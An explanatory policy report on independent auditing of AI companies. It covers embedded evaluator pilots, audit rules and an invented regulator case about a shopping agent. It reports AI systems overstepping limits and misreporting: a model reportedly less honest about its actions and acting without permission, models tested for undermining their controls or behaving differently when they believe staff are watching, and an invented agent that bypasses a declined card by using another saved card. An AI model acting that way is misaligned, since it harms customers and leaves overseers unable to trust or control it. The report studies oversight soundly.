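On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators should have no other significant business with those companies, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. A critical report could also make customers more reluctant to buy the Anthropic products that Accenture promotes.

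The letter's conditions allow Anthropic's direct payment because they rule out only payment that depends on the findings. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this condition is too weak, because auditors there gave false reports when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

Anthropic defends direct payment by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. That is a reasonable excuse for a pilot, but it gets weaker each year the arrangement continues. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also argues for embedded evaluation in general because it lets outsiders study evidence too sensitive to publish and report reasoned conclusions from it.

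Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge.

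Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will not have access comparable to an employee's. They will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They take no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not tell the public what it found about a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

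Apollo has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

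Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alert. If no record of this exists and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than what METR had proposed. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi says this looks much like contract work, and also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The assessments aren't an audit of the company, though they may still produce valuable tests of its models and monitoring.

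Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

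OpenAI has a fair case for screening assessors for security risks, but a weaker one for choosing which employees they interview, because it may leave out those most worth hearing. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, and its terms will show whether OpenAI is moving towards Altman's pledge.

Government institutes avoid some of these conflicts. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it tests. But a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome bad news about them, and an institute without legal powers still needs the companies' cooperation. Official evaluators are most independent when they can demand access, as the EU's AI Office can, and publish without a minister's approval.

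### Too few people, too narrow a scope, too much comfort

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He adds that auditors mainly need access to people, so a million documents are no more use to them than none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

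Partnerships can ease the shortage of auditors. A lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit while security firms, universities and law firms do the parts they know best. But partnerships will not produce many more people who understand how the largest models are trained, so it would be unwise to require AAL-2 audits of every developer at once. A regulator could start with the few most advanced companies.

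Even with plenty of staff, an audit can be too narrow to be useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. An AI company could likewise commission a thorough audit of a minor risk and advertise that it had passed. Auditors should therefore be free to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

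Chiodo also worries that evaluators who work inside a company will go to staff drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Replacing evaluators after a set period would help, although each new group would need time to learn how the company works. A second team outside the company could also review the embedded team's conclusions.

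Evaluators who work inside a company could get misleading results, because a model may respond differently to staff than to customers. Researchers at Transluce changed whom a model believed it was talking to while keeping the task the same. Its answers tended to be more cautious when it believed the user worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but evaluators who test models through staff accounts should repeat some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

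These objections are strong reasons to distrust a plain statement that a company "passed an audit", but weaker reasons to do without audits, since the alternative is usually relying on the company's own claims.

### What the law requires

The main American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the "or", a company can hire someone to test its models without letting anyone audit its practices. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord.

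NPR reported at the time that no law required third-party evaluation, and that the EU's AI Act recommends it but doesn't require it. The EU's code of practice requires independent assessment in certain cases, but signing the code is voluntary. CDT, however, counts recent state laws among the American efforts to establish third-party assessment. Both accounts could be right, because a state can set up a system for recognising assessors without requiring developers to use them.

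Two California bills show how different such measures can be. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. The legal defence in SB 813 illustrates CDT's warning that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people, because such a defence would give developers a strong reason to prefer auditors who are easy to satisfy.

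Bills often change before they become law, so officials should read the official texts of Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act before relying on any summary. They should check who must have an audit and from what date, who may carry it out, who pays, and whether the regulator gets the full report.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the act would also create a market for independent verification, which would attract engineers and eventually insurers. Such a market could ease the staff shortage, but it could also reproduce the old system in Gujarat if companies choose and pay their verifiers.

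A leaked draft bill by Anthropic was a variation on the same proposal. thezvi judges it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and possibly no better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. If Congress replaces state audit rules, officials should compare the duties it removes with those it adds.

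### What an audit report should publish

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions of an evaluation. The table combines ideas from that standard, Brundage and colleagues' proposal and the terms of the recent pilots.

| Item | What the public report should state |
|---|---|
| Scope and assurance level | Which systems, practices and risks the auditors examined, what they left out and why |
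| Money and ties | Who chose and paid the auditors, and any shares, other business, recent jobs or close relationships |
| Access refused | Every request the company declined, and how this affected the conclusions |
| Redactions | Where each one is, its general reason, and whether the auditors accept it |
| Disagreements | The company's objections, the auditors' replies and any changes made at the company's request |
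| Expiry date | When the conclusions lapse if nothing else happens |
| Triggers for a new audit | Which changes or incidents end their validity sooner |

Refusing access should count against a company unless it has a good reason. If the developer in the earlier example won't show its alerts, the auditors should report that they could not confirm its claim that it investigates them, rather than leave the claim out. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

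Redactions are harder to judge because readers can't see what is missing. A company may have good reason to hide the evidence for a conclusion, but it should not be able to remove the conclusion. Amodei has said that Anthropic is not allowed to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and OpenAI has accepted the same rule for Apollo. Someone independent still has to enforce that rule. OpenAI's safety committee will get Transluce's full findings, which is useful, but the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a regulator should get the unredacted report too. If the company publishes its own summary, the auditors should confirm in writing that it is fair.

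Reports should also show how the company influenced the text. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final version. Letting a company correct factual errors is fair, and a short list of the changes would let readers check that the company did nothing more.

UK AISI recommends giving enough detail for others to replicate the results and stating the uncertainties behind any claim about the real world. For an audit, this means a second auditor with the same access should be able to follow the reasoning and repeat the main checks.

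Expiry dates matter because developers often change their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing things, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. They also recommend a separate review after a new release or a serious incident, and software that watches continuously for changes in a system's settings. They note that experts haven't agreed how large a change should require a new audit, so auditors have to define this in each report. For a shopping agent, the auditors might write that their conclusion covers one named version with a payment limit of $100, and that it lapses after six months, or immediately if the developer changes the model, raises the limit or discovers an unauthorised payment.

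## Weighing the evidence for a decision: a worked case

An official deciding about an AI agent usually has several pieces of evidence, which differ in quality and bear on different questions. The official can best weigh them by stating the claim on which the decision depends, judging how well each piece supports it, and checking whether the pieces share a weakness. Three tests that use the same faulty tasks are hardly better than one. Agreement between a benchmark and a live trial is stronger evidence, because the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Averaging the results does not work. If an agent scores 92% on a benchmark and gets 97.75% of purchases right in a trial, the average of 94.9% does not describe its performance on either the test tasks or the real purchases.

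No established method does all of this for AI agents. Medicine, safety engineering and recent reporting standards each provide part of one.

### GRADE: how medicine rates evidence

The World Health Organization and many other medical bodies rate evidence with a system called GRADE. Reviewers rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, each of which has an equivalent in evidence about AI agents.

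| Reason to lower confidence | Equivalent problem with an agent |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The developer's staff chose the tasks or graded the results |
| Inconsistency | Two tests of the same ability give very different error rates |
| Indirectness | The test used another version of the agent, or easier requests than customers make |
| Imprecision | There were few runs, so the confidence interval is wide |
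| Publication bias | Failed tests may have gone unreported |

Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the known biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

Under GRADE, reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, and the overall rating is normally the lowest one among the outcomes critical to the decision. For a shopping agent, strong evidence that it picks the right goods would not make up for weak evidence that it spends only what it is allowed to. Certainty in the evidence is also separate from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient would otherwise probably die.

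The ratings depend on judgement, so trained reviewers can disagree. The starting points do not carry over to AI, since nobody has established whether benchmark evidence should start with a high or low rating. A developer can also quickly replace the model behind an agent, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Medicine gives little weight to a report of a single patient, but a single sound run can prove that an agent is able to do something.

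### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

Suppose a company claims that no customer can lose more than $300 a month through its shopping agent. That claim might depend on two smaller ones: that the card issuer enforces the limit, and that the agent can't use any other card. If the agent can use a second card, the main claim fails, even if the evidence about the limit is good.

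OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in the Indian Express, reports that the guidelines include tamper-proof storage of transcripts and alerts that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover deployment to staff or customers, so a payments regulator could use the form of the argument but little of its content.

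OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said in November that the company had introduced safety cases and that models must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. The outside assessments described in the previous section are meant to complement these measures. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The other claims depend heavily on the last one, because finding no attempts would be much less reassuring if OpenAI could not detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

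thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the September guidelines far better than current practice, but not enough to make a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about arguments that work by listing risks, presumably because a list can omit the one that matters. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if something stopped it. Regulators should adopt that rule for agents, because a blocked attempt reveals a tendency that the next safeguard may not stop.

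A safety case can also become paperwork for a decision people have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. The best protection is to have someone outside the company try to find flaws in the argument.

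Even a sound argument does not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. For a payments agent, the regulator should decide this before it reads the company's argument.

### STREAM and NIST's draft guidance

STREAM is a checklist for reports on tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It covers six subjects: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with human or other baselines, and the interpretation of the results.

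Some of its questions are useful for almost any test. Which results would show that the model has the dangerous ability, and which would rule it out? Exactly which version of the model did the evaluators test, and how many times? How long did staff have to interpret the results before release, and did anyone disagree? If publishing an answer would help criminals, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body and publishing that body's statement about it.

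The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. It also assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, so officials should check whether a final version has replaced it before citing it.

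One of those comments, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) by researchers at Princeton, argues that 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks the agent's work but not when the agent works alone. It also asks evaluators to report how serious the failures are, since a badly formatted answer and an unauthorised purchase lower an ordinary accuracy score by the same amount.

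Even with this guidance, the regulator still has to make the decision. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, does not cover how to interpret results. It also does not cover tests of agents, and refers readers to NIST's draft and other work for those. NIST has since proposed a four-stage method for organisations that want to build a test for their own purpose, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

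### What an evidence file should contain

Together, these methods suggest a minimum set of documents for any decision about an agent.

| Contents | Minimum detail | Comes mainly from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and decision rule | The exact claim and the results that would lead to each decision, dated before the tests | STREAM and safety cases |
| Configuration | Model version, scaffold, instructions, tools, spending limits and active safeguards | STREAM |
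| Every test | Counts of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones | GRADE |
| Every error | Its cause and cost, and whether anyone could reverse it | The Princeton comment |
| Comparison | How well people or ordinary software do the same job | STREAM |
| Argument | How each item supports the claim, and on what assumptions | Safety cases |
| Doubts | Reasons for lowering confidence, and any disagreement among the people who judged the evidence | GRADE and STREAM |
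| Expiry | The date or changes that end the file's validity | Audit practice |

The regulator also needs access to the transcripts and payment records, because without them it can check only whether the file is complete. A file for a small trial might be ten pages long.

### An invented case: shopping without confirmation

This case and its figures are invented. A payments regulator must decide whether a company's agent may buy goods costing up to $100 without asking the customer to confirm. The company expects two million purchases a month. An error means the wrong goods, price or delivery, or any payment the customer did not authorise.

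Before opening the file, the regulator writes down its decision rule.

| Decision | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Permit fully | The error rate is below 0.1%, and the agent resists deliberate attempts to cheat it |
| Permit with caps and monitoring | The error rate is below 5%, and controls outside the agent limit every loss |
| Refuse | Neither of the above |

These thresholds are policy choices, and statistics can't supply them. Even an error rate of 0.1% would mean 2,000 errors a month.

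The company submits a video, a benchmark score of 92% and a trial of 400 purchases with 9 errors.

In the company's video, the agent buys a pair of running shoes for $80. The company presents this as proof that the agent is ready to work alone, but does not say how many attempts it filmed. The video shows only that the agent can complete a purchase. The trial's 391 correct purchases already prove that, so the regulator can set the video aside.

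The agent passed 460 of 500 simulated shopping tasks (92%), and the company offers this benchmark result as evidence of reliability. In separate guidance on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. On similar simulated tasks, the agent's accuracy is probably between 89% and 94%. Neither the 92% nor this range is an estimate of its accuracy in real shops.

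An 8% error rate would mean 160,000 bad purchases a month, which seems inconsistent with the trial, so the regulator asks for the result of each task. In 26 of the 40 failures, the agent gave up without buying anything, which wastes the customer's time but not their money. In the other 14, or 2.8% of all tasks, it bought the wrong thing, which is close to the trial's error rate. This supports the trial only modestly, because the company ran the benchmark with an earlier scaffold.

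**The trial** is by far the best evidence, since the agent spent real money in real shops and nobody approved its purchases. A hundred of the company's employees made four requests each. They also reported the errors, so they may have missed some. The regulator's staff spend a few days comparing the other 391 purchases with the original requests, receipts and bank records, and find no more errors. Checking 50 at random would not have been enough, because even if all 50 had been correct, there could still have been as many as about 20 errors (5.8%) among the other 341.

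The regulator lowers its confidence for indirectness because the trial's users were employees rather than members of the public. Employees probably know how to word a request so that the agent understands it, and none of them tried to cheat the agent. The trial supports a claim about cooperative users, but some members of the public will not be cooperative.

### What nine errors mean

Nine errors in 400 purchases is a rate of 2.25%. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 4.2%, using the Wilson method, which works well for small percentages. The spreadsheet formula given earlier gives a lower end of 1.0%, which would not affect the decision. At two million purchases a month, the agent would make about 45,000 errors (range about 24,000 to 84,000). If the average error costs customers $40, they would lose about $1.8 million a month before refunds.

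The errors also differ in kind.

| Error | Number | Did the customer authorise a payment of this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong size or model | 5 | Yes |
| Same order placed twice | 2 | Yes, but only once |
| Unwanted subscription added | 1 | No |
| Paid with a second card after the issuer declined the first | 1 | No |

The last two are the most worrying. Two in 400 would mean about 10,000 such payments a month, although with so few cases the estimate ranges from roughly 1,200 to 36,000.

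Four of the five wrong items came from a single clothing shop whose size menu the agent misread. The company proposes to block the shop and leave its 20 purchases out of the count, which would cut the error rate to 1.3% (5 of 380). Blocking the shop is sensible because these failures are predictable. But leaving out the shop where an agent did worst would make any agent's error rate look better, so the regulator should keep using 2.25% until new purchases confirm the improvement.

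The trial also rules out full permission for this version of the agent. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of nine or more errors in 400 independent purchases would be about 1 in 2 billion. More testing of this version will not show that it meets that rate, so the company has to improve the agent and start a new count.

As calculated earlier, the improved agent would need about 3,000 independent purchases without an error to support a rate below 0.1%. Even an agent that errs only once in 10,000 purchases would have a 26% chance of failing this test. The regulator could instead allow at most one error in about 4,750 purchases. That would be equally strong evidence, and the same agent would pass 92% of the time. The company has to choose between the two tests beforehand, because extending the test after seeing an error would give it two chances to pass.

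### The decision: permit with caps and monitoring

The trial meets the 5% standard, since the top of the interval is 4.2%. But the second-card payment shows that a limit on one card does not cap a customer's losses. The regulator therefore permits the service for three months on these conditions:

- The agent gets one card, on which the issuer enforces limits of $100 per purchase and $300 a month and blocks repeat payments. The agent can't reach any card saved in the customer's shop accounts.
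- The company may enrol at most 5,000 customers and make 20,000 purchases a month. At the trial's error rate this means about 450 errors a month, or 840 at the top of the interval. The most the agent could spend is $1.5 million a month.
- Customers get a message after each purchase and have an hour to cancel it. The company refunds every error.
- An outside body checks 500 randomly chosen purchases a month, and the service stops if it finds 25 or more errors. At the present error rate, a false alarm would occur in fewer than one month in 1,000. If the rate rose to 7%, the check would have about a 97% chance of detecting it in the first month.
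- The service also stops if the agent makes any payment that the card's limits should have blocked.

The company could reasonably object that people also order the wrong size or click twice, and that this standard is stricter than the one customers apply to themselves. The file has no human comparison to answer this objection, but the company could supply one by having similar customers place similar orders themselves. If those customers make mistakes in 2% of orders, the regulator could fairly relax its 0.1% standard for wrong items. It should not relax the standard for unauthorised payments, because customers who order for themselves rarely make those.

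The regulator would refuse if it learned that the company had run other trials and left them out, if the card issuer could not enforce the limits, or if the outside checkers found another payment from a card the agent was not supposed to reach. Full permission would require an improved agent, about 3,000 error-free purchases by ordinary customers, and a separate test in which people hired to cheat the agent mostly fail. Between refusal and full permission, the regulator could raise the limit on customers in steps. Three months of checks would cover 1,500 purchases and, if the error rate held, narrow its estimated range to about 1.6–3.2%.

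### When a new version makes the result void

The permission covers one named combination of model, scaffold, tools and limits, because changing any of them could change the error rate. Newer models are not always safer. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. If OpenAI had released it and the shopping company had switched to it automatically, the agent could have become worse in both respects, and both matter when nobody confirms its purchases.

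Reliability has also improved much more slowly than accuracy, so a higher benchmark score alone does not justify extending the old permission to a new model. A new scaffold needs the same caution, since one model got two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores depending on its scaffold.

Requiring a full new trial after every small change would discourage the company from fixing faults. After a minor repair, such as teaching the agent to read the clothing shop's menu, the company could rerun the benchmark and have the agent buy a sample of new items from that shop. Rerunning only the nine failed requests would prove little, because the company knows them and can fix each one separately. A new model, an additional tool or a higher spending limit should require a new trial.

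Repeating the trial at its original size may not be enough to confirm an improvement. If the new version made 2 errors in 400 purchases instead of 9, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time between two equally reliable versions.

A cheaper first step is to let the new version choose purchases for the same customers as the old one, without paying for anything. If the two disagree on 3% of 10,000 requests, staff need to read only 300 cases to see which version was right. This comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make and anything that goes wrong during payment, so the new version would still need a live trial before the company expands the service.

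### The same file and a question about serious harm

If the regulator instead asks whether the agent could help criminals commit fraud on a scale that threatens the payment system, it first has to define the harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A payments regulator would probably choose a much lower threshold.

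The second-card payment is now the most important item in the file. It was one of nine purchasing errors, and the company refunded $62. But the transcript shows that the issuer declined the first card because the purchase would have exceeded its limit, and that the agent then found a card saved in the customer's shop account and used it. The agent bypassed a financial control without anyone asking it to. The 399 purchases in which this did not happen are no evidence that the agent can't do it. Using a saved card is still far from large-scale fraud, so the regulator should treat the payment as a reason for further tests, not as proof of the larger claim.

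The video's value also depends on what it shows. Footage of the agent buying shoes doesn't help with this decision. If the video had shown the agent getting past a bank's identity check, that one success, if genuine and unaided, would prove it can do so, even if many other attempts had failed.

The benchmark provides almost no evidence either way, because shopping tasks do not test the skills that fraud requires. The trial provides little more, because no employee asked the agent to steal. It does provide some evidence about whether the agent commits fraud unasked, but 400 purchases without fraud are still compatible with a fraud rate of up to 0.75%, or about 15,000 purchases a month.

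The regulator would therefore need different evidence. Specialists should try to get the agent to commit fraud in a simulated banking system, with the model's safeguards off and a generous budget, and then repeat the attempt with the safeguards on. They should also measure uplift, or how much better people do with the agent's help than with existing tools. NIST's draft guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

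The burden of proof should also shift to the company. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI said that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, but left open who would enforce this. Under such a rule, the shopping company would have to make a safety case and could not rely on the absence of fraud in its trial. The regulator could refuse permission on fairly weak evidence of danger if the possible harm were large and irreversible.

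The regulator might still let the three-month shopping service continue while specialists run these tests. The agent can use only one capped card per customer, so the service gives it little opportunity for large-scale fraud. Refusing the service would not change what the underlying model can do, and criminals might be able to use that model through another product. If the tests show that the model can commit serious fraud, the regulator should ask the model's developer who has access to it, with what safeguards, and how quickly the developer can withdraw that access.
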